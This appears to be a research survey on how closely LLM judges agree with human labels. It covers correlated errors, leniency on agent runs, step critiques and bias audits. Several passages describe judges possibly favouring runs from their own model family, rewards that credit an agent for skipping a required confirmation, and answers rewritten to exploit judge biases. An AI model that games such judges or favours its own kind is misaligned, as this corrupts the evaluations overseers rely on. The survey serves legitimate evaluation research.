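The average of k judges' votes is about as noisy as the average of k / (1 + (k − 1)φ̄) independent votes. To calculate φ̄, score each judge's answers 1 if wrong and 0 if right, then average the correlation between these scores over all pairs of judges. If the judges' errors are independent, φ̄ is 0 and the formula gives k. On MNLI, φ̄ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise this number above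 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench's answer pairs and compared the majority vote with the best single judge and with nine independent judges of the same individual accuracy:

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
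| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Without labels, nobody can identify the best single judge, so a vote may still be the safer choice. But even a unanimous vote is less reliable than it seems. All nine judges agreed on 319 of the MNLI items, and 9.1% of those verdicts contradicted the human majority. If the judges' errors had been independent, the rate would have been about 0.02%.

A low number of effective votes doesn't prove that judges share mistakes, because wrong labels have the same effect. Suppose nine judges each pick the better of two answers 90% of the time, with independent errors. If 10% of the labels are wrong, the judges that answer those items correctly will all appear to err. The correlation between the judges' apparent errors is then 0.39, and the nine judges appear to provide only 2.2 effective votes.

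This could matter on RewardBench, where the error rate is so small that a few wrong labels would account for much of it. Wrong labels are a less likely explanation on MNLI, where each label pools the judgments of 100 people. Even on the 179 items where at least 80% of those people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 votes.

For comparison, Kohli estimated that human panels with ten simulated members are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes. By the same formula, panels of nine would be worth about 3.9 to 5.5.

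### Consensus among judges and consensus among people

If the judges' shared view were also the human one, correlated verdicts would do no harm. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, tested this on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges rated every answer. The correlations between pairs of raters were:

| Rubric | Two people | Two judges | Judge and person | Share of human level | Corrected for noise |
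|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% | 0.58 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% | 0.67 |

Mukherjee and colleagues call the task quality rubric objective, because raters can verify its requirements, and the other two rubrics subjective. On the subjective rubrics, AI judges agree with one another about as much as human raters do, but they agree much less with the human raters.

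The last column divides the judge–person correlation by √(r_people × r_judges), the standard correction for random noise in both sets of ratings. If judges and people were both noisy raters of the same quality, the result would be about 1. Random noise in the human ratings can't explain the gap, because it would also lower the agreement between people.

Averaging several judges helps up to a point. On task quality, the average of two judges agreed with the other raters better than a held-out person did. On the subjective rubrics, even the average of all five agreed less well than the held-out person, and Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that no number of judges would close the gap.

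That conclusion rests on a doubtful extrapolation, which assumes that each added judge helps about 0.6 times as much as the one before. The usual formula for averaging equally correlated scores reproduces the published correlations to within 0.01, and it implies that the benefit of adding judges shrinks more slowly. It predicts that matching one person would still take about 10 similar judges on hallucinations and about 16 on linguistic acceptability.

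The contrast between objective and subjective rubrics also relies on a single objective rubric. The correlation between two judges exceeded the correlation between a judge and a person by an amount that varied widely by language, from 0.227 in Bengali to 0.005 in Telugu.

### Which way judges err

On graded criteria, most judges in Rao and Callison-Burch's study were stricter than people. With yes-or-no verdicts, the direction depends on the task.

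**Riddles.** In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers from 62 communities wrote riddles about their own cultures, and AI models tried to solve them. Two judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, compared the answers with a reference. Overall, on the 4,018 answers that two native speakers labelled, the judges agreed with the speakers about as well as the speakers agreed with each other (kappa of 0.79 to 0.81, compared with 0.80).

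Each judge rejected 25 to 29% of the answers that people had marked as valid but different from the reference, such as another accepted name for the same game, but only about 5% of those marked simply as correct. Native speakers often disagreed about which of these two groups a correct answer belonged in, but that disagreement would narrow the gap between the rates rather than create it.

The judges were instead too lenient on the strongest models. Both accepted 9.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of GPT-5.5's, perhaps because these models' wrong answers are more plausible. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors, so requiring both to agree removes only some of them.

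In *Beyond Case Law*, Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to grade its own answers to questions about Korean fire-safety rules, with the fire agency's official replies as references. Its grades matched the human labels on 88.3% of the answers. It wrongly rejected 10.8% and wrongly accepted 0.9%.

In other words, it accepted 85% of the answers that people accepted and 3% of those they rejected. That corresponds to a d′ of about 2.9 and a criterion of 0.4, so it separated the two groups well but was stricter than people were. Chae and colleagues found that it mostly penalised answers that gave more specific details than a concise official reply. They also mention that it rejected some correct answers as too vague.

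**Explanations of software failures.** In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people and three AI judges gave pass-or-fail verdicts on 24 explanations of why a program had failed:

| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 0.86 |
| Explains the cause clearly | 78% | 93% | 0.74 |
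| Suggests usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 0.88 |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 0.58 |

The judges rated explanations as brief far more often than people did. People found this criterion the hardest and were never unanimous on it. On average, two-thirds of them sided with the majority, so even a judge that always matched the majority would have had an agreement of only 0.67.

Porbeck and colleagues' data can't support their conclusion that the judges are a reliable substitute for people on the other three criteria. A judge that passed everything would have scored 0.91, 0.78 and 0.90 for agreement with people, higher than the real judges. The published averages also imply that at least half of the participants passed each explanation on these criteria, so the study had no clear failures for a judge to find.

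### Possible explanations

Rao and Callison-Burch suggest several possible causes of the judges' shared errors but say they can't distinguish between them with their data. One is that judges read criteria too literally. TypeSafe warns that Jev may do this with negation and with the scope of a question. But the LLM judges were instructed to take care with both, and they still repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors. Holding answers too closely to a reference could explain the rejected riddle and legal answers, but not the leniency about brevity.

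There is better evidence for unstated rating conventions as a cause of disagreement. One FED criterion is whether a chatbot "is able to recover from errors that it makes". Some raters chose "not applicable", usually noting that the chatbot had made no errors. The label averages only the remaining ratings, which probably came mostly from people who had seen an error. Jev declined to answer for 17 of the 25 dialogues and wrongly said "No" for the other eight. The Decider answered for seven and wrongly said "No" each time. The criterion gave them no instructions for conversations without errors.

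Conventions might also explain the low essay scores, because the human raters had training and the judges saw only short descriptions of each level. The Decider is the main counterexample. It saw the same descriptions as the other judges, but when it rated each level separately and averaged, it matched 51.0% of the essay labels, almost the same share as a held-out person. Most of its training data came from a large collection of existing datasets, which may have taught it how people use rating scales. That collection included HelpSteer2's human ratings, so the Decider's good result on HelpSteer2 deserves less weight.

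Shared training is also plausible, but each developer's own methods can't be the whole explanation. In Kohli's data, the error correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same developer and 0.39 for models from different ones. The highest value, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mukherjee and colleagues also found that their most similar pairs of judges came from different developers. Training on overlapping web text or on other models' output could produce this pattern. For instance, the Decider's developers used a sibling of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some of its training data.

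Finally, some labels measure something other than the named criterion, which adding raters would not fix. HelpSteer2's correctness ratings correlate at 0.94 with its overall helpfulness ratings, and always guessing the same level matched more of its labels than Jev or any LLM judge did. On LFQA, guessing based only on whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user wrote the answer matched 68.1% of the labels, and no judge did significantly better.

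Rao and Callison-Burch suggest giving untrained people the same criterion texts as the judges. If those people also scored the essays about a level too low, missing conventions would be the likely cause. If their scores matched those of the trained raters, the cause would more likely be something the judges have in common.

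## Comparisons with human labels on agent runs

The record of an agent's run can have hundreds of steps, and people can label whether the agent reached the goal, which steps were wrong, and why. An AI judge may agree with people about one of these and disagree about the others.

### A right outcome with a wrong step

In an invented example, a customer asks a shop's AI agent to exchange a red kettle for a blue one. The shop's rules say that the agent must describe the exchange and wait for a "yes" before placing it. The agent takes four steps:

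1. It finds the customer's account.
2. It opens the order and looks up the blue kettle.
3. It places the exchange without asking for confirmation.
4. It tells the customer, who is happy.

Three judges review the run:

| | Outcome | Wrong step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human label** | success | 3 | no confirmation |
| **Judge A** | success | none | – |
| **Judge B** | success | 3 | wrong kettle |
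| **Judge C** | success | 3 | no confirmation |

All three agree with people about the outcome, B and C also agree about the step, and only C agrees about the reason.

Even the outcome label depends on a convention. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) told annotators to fail a run if the agent had not obtained or verified its answer on the computer, even if the answer was correct. A similar rule about confirmations would make the kettle run a failure, and all three judges would then be wrong about the outcome.

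### Why runs take so long to label

Whether a step is good often depends on what comes later. Opening the wrong menu is harmless if the agent closes it at once, but it is the start of a serious mistake if the agent spends the next fifty steps there. A goal can also look impossible until the agent finds the right option in a submenu.

Annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* answered four questions about every step: which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress and whether it completed the subgoal. Each run took 5 to 20 hours to annotate. All 305 runs, with about 16,800 steps, took more than 5,000 hours.

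Asking annotators only about the outcome takes much less time. Sun and colleagues spent roughly 800 hours on 1,019 runs, or about 47 minutes per run, even though three people labelled each one. Checking errors that a judge has already flagged takes even less time. In *Counsel*, by Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026), this usually took a single annotator 20 to 30 minutes per run, but nobody looked for errors that the judge had missed.

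### Outcomes of phone runs

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tested 30 judges (six judging methods, each run with five models) on 492 successful and 439 failed runs. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash with a simple prompt and up to 48 screenshots, matched 90.9% of the human labels, and the worst matched 76.4%. Pairs of annotators agreed with each other slightly less often, but the judge was compared with labels that people had settled on after discussion, which are easier to match.

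The best judge was somewhat lenient. It accepted 96% of the successful runs but also 15% of the failed ones. Other judges were strict, and the same model could be either, depending on the method. These are the results for GPT-5-mini, with the last column worked out from the published scores:

| Method | Main evidence | Accuracy | Successes accepted | Failures accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt | up to 48 screenshots | 91% | 95% | 14% |
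| SPA-Bench | all screenshots, with actions marked | 91% | 96% | 15% |
| AndroidArena | text of actions and screen contents | 88% | 89% | 12% |
| AgentRewardBench | last screenshot and a summary of the steps | 83% | 75% | 9% |
| A3, essential states | screenshots, checked one subgoal at a time | 78% | 64% | 6% |
| A3, final state | last screenshot and its contents | 76% | 62% | 7% |

The paper describes GPT-based judges as conservative and Qwen-based ones as permissive, based on runs that at least four of the five existing methods (excluding the simple prompt) got wrong. With GPT-5-mini, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that the judges rejected. In one, the agent had created the right folder and then moved to another screen. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that the judges accepted. In one, the agent opened an arbitrary parking lot when the user had asked for the nearest.

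With SPA-Bench's method, Qwen accepted about 40% of the failed runs and GPT-5-mini accepted 15%. But in the table, GPT-5-mini was strict mainly when it saw little beyond the last screen or had to confirm every subgoal separately, so "conservative" describes the combination of model and method better than the model alone.

With the simple prompt, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 83.8% with only the last screenshot to 90.8% with 48 screenshots. It fell to 86.7% with 192, which the researchers had shrunk to keep the total number of pixels the same.

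How often judges accepted failed runs also depended on the agent under test. With the simple prompt, GPT-5-mini as judge accepted 37.5% of the failed runs by an agent that also used GPT-5-mini, and 10.7% of other agents' failures. The other four judge models also accepted more of the GPT-5-mini agent's failures, by about 16 points on average. That agent was the most successful of the four in every source of tasks, so its failures may be harder to spot. GPT-5-mini's gap as judge was about 11 points larger than the other judges' average, which could reflect favouritism, but this estimate is based on only 56 failed runs and has a 95% interval from 1 to 21 points. Over all six methods, the paper found no clear favouritism.

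### Outcomes on computers and the web

Sun and colleagues collected runs of up to 100 steps on Windows, Ubuntu, Android and live websites. If the three annotators disagreed, two senior reviewers examined the run together and decided. The final set has 440 successes and 579 failures.

Claude Opus 4.8 matched 89.7% of the human labels, the most of 27 models, though GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were within 0.2 points. Across all the judges, wrongly accepted failures outnumbered wrongly rejected successes by three to one, in small part because the dataset contains more failures than successes. The most accurate judges were much less lenient. Opus 4.8 accepted 11% of failures and rejected 9% of successes, while Qwen3-VL-30B accepted more than half of the failures. Claude Haiku 4.5 was stricter, rejecting 19% of successes and accepting 13% of failures.

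On a harder subset of 284 runs, Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7%, the same score a judge would get by failing every run. It wasn't simply guessing "fail", since it caught 70% of the failures and accepted 70% of the successes. Its low score should also be compared with human performance, because most of these runs were ones the annotators had disagreed about. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, at least one of them is wrong, so the annotators' own first verdicts on such runs were right at most two-thirds of the time on average.

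Failed runs were markedly longer than successful ones. Sun and colleagues also tried the judges on older benchmarks and found that wrong acceptances on desktop tasks were concentrated in long runs. Long runs may be harder to check, but a lenient judge errs mostly on failed runs, so its mistakes would be concentrated in long runs even if length had no effect on its accuracy. Testing whether length itself matters would require comparing short and long failed runs of a similar kind.

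The judges normally saw the last five screenshots and the text of the agent's thoughts and actions at every step. Removing the text lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Changing which screenshots the judges saw moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5 to 7% of verdicts, about as many as rerunning the same judge with some randomness (6 to 9%).

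Screenshots mattered more in the phone study, perhaps because the simple prompt there omitted the agent's reasoning, so the screenshots added more information.

Sun and colleagues conclude that judges are lenient because they rely on the agent's account, which often ends with a claim of success. This is plausible, and failures visible only on the screen were among the hardest to catch. But removing all the text also removes the record of what the agent did, so deleting only the closing claim would be a better test.

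Training can remove much of the leniency. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on nearly 100,000 judgments that several strong judges had agreed on, then trained it further on failures that looked like successes. The model's accuracy rose from 76.7% to 86.1%. It caught 86% of failures instead of 60%, but accepted 87% of successes instead of 99%. In signal-detection terms, its criterion moved from about −1.0 to 0, while d′ fell from 2.5 to 2.2. The training therefore seems to have corrected a misplaced cut-off more than it improved the judge's ability to tell success from failure.

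### Flagged steps and the reasons given

Pisupati and colleagues had judges check every step of agents' runs on two kinds of task, customer service for an online shop and data science. For each step, the judge decided whether it contained an error and wrote a short critique. Three data scientists, each with over ten years of experience, then reviewed the flagged steps. They labelled each critique as "spot on", as right about the location but poorly reasoned, or as wrong to flag the step.

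The paper reports that the strongest judge agreed with people on about 88% of locations and 65% of reasons. The published counts, pooled over all 1,131 critiques, give slightly lower figures:

| Judge | Flags | Right step | Right step and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 248 | 87% | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high reasoning effort | 430 | 84% | 58% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, low reasoning effort | 453 | 59% | 35% |

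All of these judges are open-weight models from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. Raising GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning effort from low to high cut the share of its flags that were false alarms from 41% to 16%.

These percentages measure precision, not recall. The annotators reviewed only the flagged steps in runs with at least one flag, because looking for unflagged errors would have meant repeating the judge's entire review. Judge A in the kettle example raised no flag, so the annotators would not have seen its mistake.

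GPT-OSS-120B with high effort found 362 real errors and Qwen3 found 216, although the two look about equally good in the table. If the runs contained 500 errors, GPT-OSS caught 72% of them and Qwen3 caught 43%; if there were 1,000, the rates were 36% and 22%. The data show that GPT-OSS missed fewer errors, but not how many either judge missed. To estimate that, someone would have to label a random sample of unflagged steps, including steps from runs with no flags.

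Precision also depends on the agent. On the shop tasks, people rejected 11% of the high-effort judge's flags on GPT-OSS-20B's runs and 24% on Qwen3's. Qwen3 probably made fewer errors, since all the judges flagged it less often, and precision falls when errors are rarer.

The human labels have two possible biases. The annotators could see how the run continued, whereas the judge saw only the steps up to the one it was judging, so some of the flags they rejected may have been reasonable at the time. They also read the judge's critique before deciding, which may have persuaded them to accept it. AgentJudgeBench has the same risk. All three annotators labelled 15 of the runs, with good agreement (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78), but only one annotator labelled each of the other runs.

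### A verdict on every step

*OSWorld-Pro* can measure misses as well as false alarms, because people labelled every step whether or not a judge had flagged it. A reviewer first labelled each run without seeing the annotator's work, which provides a human baseline. The judge received each run in a single request, sometimes with hundreds of screenshots. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle requests that large, so the results cover only that model family.

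The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 for "yes" and the F1 for "no", which keeps a judge from doing well by always giving the common answer:

| Question about a step | Second person | GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning effort |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal does it target? | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Does the step make progress? | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 97.6 | 94.3 |

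The judge is nearly as good as a person at recognising which subgoal a step targets and when a subgoal is complete. The result for completion slightly overstates the judge's accuracy, because each question counts only the steps where the judge answered the previous one correctly.

The judge is weakest on feasibility, where it mostly errs by calling infeasible subgoals feasible. People called the subgoal infeasible on 15.3% of steps, and the judge did so on only 5.1%. Its macro-F1 of 61.9 is a modest improvement on the roughly 46 that a judge would get by always answering "feasible". The same model did better without reasoning, answering "infeasible" on 9.7% of steps and scoring 67.5.

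Two people working separately agreed well on feasibility and progress, with kappas of 0.85 and 0.87, although the paper suggests that these are more subjective. Under their detailed guidelines, checking earlier work usually doesn't count as progress, and making a substitute for a missing file doesn't make a subgoal feasible. The judge's published prompt contains neither rule, so, as with the essay ratings, the judge may have lacked the human raters' conventions. Giving it the full guidelines would be an easy way to test this.

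### Overall winners and single dimensions

Splitting an overall verdict into dimensions is another way to ask finer questions. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had AI systems write evaluation plans and code for 20 agents, so the items judged were packages of evaluation material rather than agent runs. Three experts compared 40 pairs of packages without knowing which system had written which. One package in each pair came from the researchers' own system, EvalAgent, and the other from a simpler version without its specialised instructions.

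An agentic judge running on Claude Opus 4.5 read the same files. It picked the same overall winner as the majority of experts in 39 of the 40 pairs, but matched them on only 150 of 200 single dimensions:

| Dimension | Weight in the judge's overall score | Matches out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of the metrics | 30% | 39 |
| Fulfilment of the user's requirements | 15% | 38 |
| Quality of the code | 25% | 29 |
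| Match between plan and code | 15% | 24 |
| Quality of the plan | 15% | 20 |

Part of the drop from 97.5% to 75% comes from how the points add up. A package that wins on the first three dimensions has 70% of the points, so the judge can get the other two dimensions wrong without changing the winner.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the low agreement on the last two dimensions to subjectivity. But the experts agreed with one another almost perfectly (Fleiss' kappa of 0.923), so subjectivity seems an unlikely explanation unless their few disagreements were mostly on those two dimensions.

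The pairs were also lopsided, with experts preferring EvalAgent in 79.5% of comparisons and calling 10.5% ties. These percentages appear to refer to the 200 dimension verdicts, since they match whole counts of 159 wins and 21 ties. If so, a judge that always chose EvalAgent would have matched more of the verdicts than the real judge did. A high score for overall winners is similarly weak evidence when one side nearly always wins.

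### Which agreement is needed for which use

Finer questions are not always harder for a judge. GPT-5.6 Sol did well at spotting completed subgoals, which usually leave a visible change on the screen. It did much worse at judging feasibility, which depends on what the agent could still have done. Judges also struggled when Sun and colleagues asked them to grade how well the actions in successful runs served the user's intent. GPT-5.5 did best, with an average recall of 58.7% over the two possible grades, but always giving the same grade would score 50%.

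Agreement on outcomes is enough for comparing agents' success rates, so Judge A from the kettle example would be adequate. In the phone study, success rates based on the most accurate judge's verdicts had a rank correlation of 0.97 with those based on human labels, across 24 combinations of agent and benchmark. The judge-based rates differed from the human-based ones by 6 percentage points on average, so they are less suitable for deciding whether an agent meets a fixed standard.

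Judges that agree with human labels on outcomes can also be used to train agents, but this is riskier. The phone researchers trained the same agent with rewards from different judges. With GPT-5-mini, which was 92.2% accurate on these tasks, the agent reached a success rate of 45.4% on the easier ones. With Qwen, which was 88.8% accurate, it reached 39.9%. With a rule-based checker, it reached 54.6%, but the same checker also scored the final test, which gave it an advantage. None of these rewards would discourage a wrong step in a successful run. If Judge A rewards the kettle run, it also rewards placing the exchange without asking, and the next customer may have wanted something else.

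For partial credit and debugging, the judge must agree with people on individual steps or subgoals. *OSWorld-Pro* reports that its judge gets the final status of 94.1% of subgoals right, compared with 95.6% for a second person, and cites this to justify using the judge to score new agents. But the benchmark's main score is the share of tasks in which an agent completes every feasible subgoal. If the judge's errors were independent, it would get all nine subgoals of a typical task right only 58% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because real errors tend to cluster, but the judge's verdicts on whole tasks still need to be compared with human labels.

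Agreement on reasons matters when someone acts on the critique. A developer following Judge B's critique would look at the right step but fix the wrong thing, and an agent following it might swap the correct kettle for another one. In Pisupati and colleagues' data, about four in ten critiques from the best judges either flagged a step that was fine or explained a real error badly.

In a small follow-up, the researchers let a judge review each step of a shop agent and trigger one retry. They compared judges given no example critiques, 20 good ones, 20 bad ones or an even mix. Only the judge with 20 good examples significantly improved the agent's results, and the gain was small.

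## Audits that search for systematic errors

A judge can match people on most items and still repeatedly make the same mistake on one kind of item. Suppose that 5% of a shop chatbot's answers concern refunds, and that the judge errs on 40% of those and on 10% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 11.5%, close to the 10% for answers that don't concern refunds. Researchers call a group of items with a common feature, such as a topic, a length or a source model, a *slice*. Bad slices are hard to find when nobody knows beforehand what their items have in common.

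General checks of a judge can easily miss systematic errors. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), a trade-press report, describes a three-part audit that Google recommended in October 2026. Teams score the same output several times to check that the scores are stable, compare the verdicts with human ones using a chance-corrected measure, and use several judges instead of one. A judge that is always too lenient about refunds passes the first check, and its kappa in the second hardly changes. Other judges won't reveal the problem if they are lenient about refunds too. Google also suggests giving each criterion its own judge, which is more useful here because it can show which criterion goes wrong.

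### Slices named in advance

The simplest audit lists features that might matter and computes the judge's error rate and offset for each slice. The human label is a good feature to start with. *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* found that judges recognised over 96% of correct outputs but caught under 25% of incorrect ones. If 90% of outputs were correct, a judge with those rates would still be right about 89% of the time. Another good feature is the criterion being judged. The judges that Porbeck and colleagues tested were far more lenient than people about brevity, but not about whether an explanation identified the problem.

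Slices of a test set quickly become too small to reveal systematic errors. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* recommends checking a judge on 30 to 50 human-rated pairs. A slice that makes up a fifth of 50 pairs has ten pairs, and a judge that errs on 20% of such pairs has an 11% chance of getting all ten right.

Thirty items are not enough either. If the judge errs on 20% of a 30-item slice and on 10% of everything else, the difference in standard errors is

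(0.20 − 0.10) / √(0.10 × 0.90 / 30) = 1.8

Even if the true error rate were 10%, six or more errors in 30 would occur 7% of the time. The direction of the errors adds some evidence. If the judge is normally as likely to be too strict as too lenient, all six errors would go in the same direction only 3% of the time.

The more slices an audit searches, the more likely it is to flag some by chance. With 40 slices and a 5% significance level, an audit of a judge that is equally good everywhere will report two bad slices on average. If the slices are independent, it has an 87% chance of reporting at least one. One remedy is a stricter significance level, but this requires more items per slice. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a slice's error rate is 20% instead of 10%, an audit needs about 86 items from that slice at the 5% level and about 170 after dividing that level by 40.

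The other remedy is to use a second sample. The auditor searches the first sample freely, defines each suspicious slice in writing, and tests only those slices on fresh items. Retesting the two false finds at the 5% level would leave an average of 0.1. The second sample also gives a fairer estimate of the error rate, because a slice that stands out among 40 usually does so partly by chance.

### Predicting the gap from features

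Features overlap, so an audit of one slice at a time can blame the wrong one. Long answers tend to contain more bold text, for instance. A regression can estimate the contribution of each feature with the others held constant. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, used the model

Z_judge = β × Z_human + γ₁X₁ + γ₂X₂ + …

Here the Zs are underlying quality scores on a continuous scale, estimated from the ratings. The Xs are features of the answer. If γ is zero for a feature, that feature doesn't help explain why the judge and people differ.

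They began with 47 features, merged those that were closely correlated, and limited the expected share of false discoveries. On about 5,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, three features were significant for all or nearly all of the six judges:

| Feature | γ for GPT-4.1 | Range over six judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | −0.54 | −2.05 to −0.54 |
| Creativity and engagement | −0.32 | −1.27 to −0.32 |
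| Bold text | +0.25 | +0.25 to +0.77 |

The judges gave less credit than people did for length and creativity, and more for bold text. With human preference held fixed, lengthening one answer by one standard deviation multiplies the odds that GPT-4.1 favours it by 0.58 (e^−0.54).

The result for length is surprising, since Google and many others warn that judges reward long answers. Both can be true if judges reward length, but less than people do.

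Noise could also produce the result, because the model has no term for random error in the judge's underlying score. A judge might value length exactly as people do but score somewhat erratically. If people generally prefer longer answers, length will then help predict the human verdict even when the judge's score is known, and the regression will wrongly indicate a bias against length. Maia Polo and colleagues caution that their estimates are associations, not causal effects. They found no significant gaps on technical questions, though that sample was smaller.

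### Items that remain hard to judge

In October 2026, Cong and colleagues asked which summaries remain hard to judge after accounting for quality and severity. They fitted the Rasch model separately to the ratings of SummEval's eight human raters and to those of 17 open-weight judges with up to 14 billion parameters. For each summary and dimension, they then calculated the *residual hardness*:

H = average of |y − ŷ| over the raters

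where y is a rater's actual score and ŷ is the score that the model expects. If the model expects a 4 from each of five judges and they give 2, 3, 4, 5 and 5, H is 1.

The judges' estimates of quality had a rank correlation of 0.37 with people's, but residual hardness had a correlation of only 0.09. Restricting the comparison to the three experts and the seven largest judges raised the first figure to 0.69 and left the second at 0.09. Some of that weakness must be noise, because an average of three residuals is a rough measure. The differences between dimensions are clearer. Counting an item as hard if it was above the median for its group of raters gave:

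| Dimension | Hard for people | Hard for judges |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency with the source | 50.8% | 74.7% |
| Coherence | 57.3% | 34.8% |
| Relevance | 43.0% | 41.6% |
| Fluency | 48.9% | 48.9% |

About 23% of the items were easy for people but hard for judges. A regression on simple text features could partly predict which ones. It scored such an item above an item outside this group 63% of the time, and 72% of the time for relevance. For consistency, the most influential features included the length of the source and the number of digits, sentences and negations, which makes sense if these judges struggle to check facts. For relevance, heavily compressed summaries were more likely to be easy for people but hard for judges.

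Residual hardness can show an auditor where to look, but not whether the judges scored too high or too low, because it ignores the sign of each residual. It can also completely miss errors that the judges share. If every judge overrates a summary on all four dimensions, the model estimates that the summary is good and predicts high scores, so the summary's residual hardness is low.

### Two groups of equal quality

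When a judge scores one company's models higher than another's, it may be biased or the models may be better. Comparing offsets separates the two:

D = (judge − people) for group A − (judge − people) for group B

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) compared an AI judge's scores with those of three human raters who did not know which model had written each text. The judge scored GPT outputs 0.33 points above the human average and Claude outputs 0.15 points above it, so D is 0.18 (p = 0.07). This difference is not statistically significant, but it doesn't prove the judge is fair, since the p-value implies a 95% interval from about zero to 0.37 points. In search, *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) found a significant bias of AI judges towards ranking systems that are themselves language models.

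Another method matches items from both groups that have the same human score, but this can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose group A has an average quality of 4 and group B of 3, and half of the variation in human scores within each group is noise. Among items that people scored 3.5, those from A were probably scored a little too low and those from B a little too high. Their true averages are 3.75 and 3.25, so a fair judge will seem to favour A by half a point. Offsets avoid this because the noise averages out over each whole group. But a judge that is lenient on weak answers and harsh on strong ones will have different offsets for A and B even if it ignores where an answer came from.

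The Rasch model can include a term for a judge's extra severity towards one group. Sachdeva and Boudol tested for this on 5,990 social media comments, each aimed at an identity group that most of its raters agreed on. They found that AI models and people differ in how sensitive they are to the target's identity. All these tests rely on human ratings to determine which items are of equal quality, so if the human raters are too harsh on comments about one group, a neutral judge will look too lenient there.

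### Automatic slice discovery

The methods so far require someone to think of the feature, whereas automatic slice discovery starts from the errors. Most early work searched tables or metadata for conditions, such as a particular nationality, under which a model did badly. Images have no such columns, so a method has to find the common feature in the pictures. A standard example is a model that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays but partly relied on chest drains, which doctors insert as treatment. It often failed on patients without a drain, who still needed treatment.

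Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, automated the search in three steps:

1. Convert every image into a list of numbers (an *embedding*) so that similar images have similar numbers.
2. Group the images by embedding, correct label and the model's prediction, so that each group contains similar images with similar errors.
3. Find the phrase whose own embedding best fits each group.

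Domino was tested on 1,235 cases built with a known bad slice. It found the slice in 36% of them, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave its exact name in 35%. An audit of this kind that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a model has no bad slices.

The same steps work for judges if the "errors" are divergences from human labels, but someone has to supply those labels and check whether each group makes sense. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025), in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, reduced the checking with an algorithm that chooses which errors to show a person, who confirms whether they belong to the same pattern, or slice. In toxicity classification, choosing the most uncertain cases gave competitive accuracy with 2 to 10% of the available information about which items belonged to the slice. People had defined these slices beforehand, so the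 experiment shows how little of this information is needed to map a known pattern, which is easier than noticing a new one.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou et al., 2026) applies the idea directly to judges, using a language model to read the errors instead of an algorithm to group them. It starts with pairs of answers with a known winner. A "teacher" model rewrites the losing answer to exploit a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. If the judge picks the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice, and the teacher reads the explanations and proposes new biases. These included preferences for novel information and for answers that match the source word for word.

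### Controlled edits

A proposed bias is only a hypothesis, and the most direct way to test it is to change one feature of an item and keep the rest the same. Any change in the verdict must then come from the edit or from random variation.

Lai and colleagues tested each proposed bias by having the teacher rewrite the losing answers in a second dataset, JudgeBench, and kept the bias if the judge's error rate rose. They confirmed 14 to 48 biases in each of seven judges, whose error rates rose by an average of 6.9 percentage points. That increase is too large to be chance, but some of the confirmed biases may be spurious. Any increase counted as confirmation, so an edit with no real effect would pass about half the time.

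Rewriting an answer also rarely changes only one feature. The researchers checked whether the rewrites had accidentally made losing answers correct, and found that this could explain less than two points. Length is a bigger concern. On another dataset, they cut the rewritten answers back to their original length:

| Losing answers | Llama 3.1 8B, error rate | Mistral 7B, error rate |
|---|---|---|
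| Original | 24.9% | 34.7% |
| Rewritten with various biases | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| The same, cut to original length | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Rewritten only to be longer, then cut | 24.6% | 29.9% |

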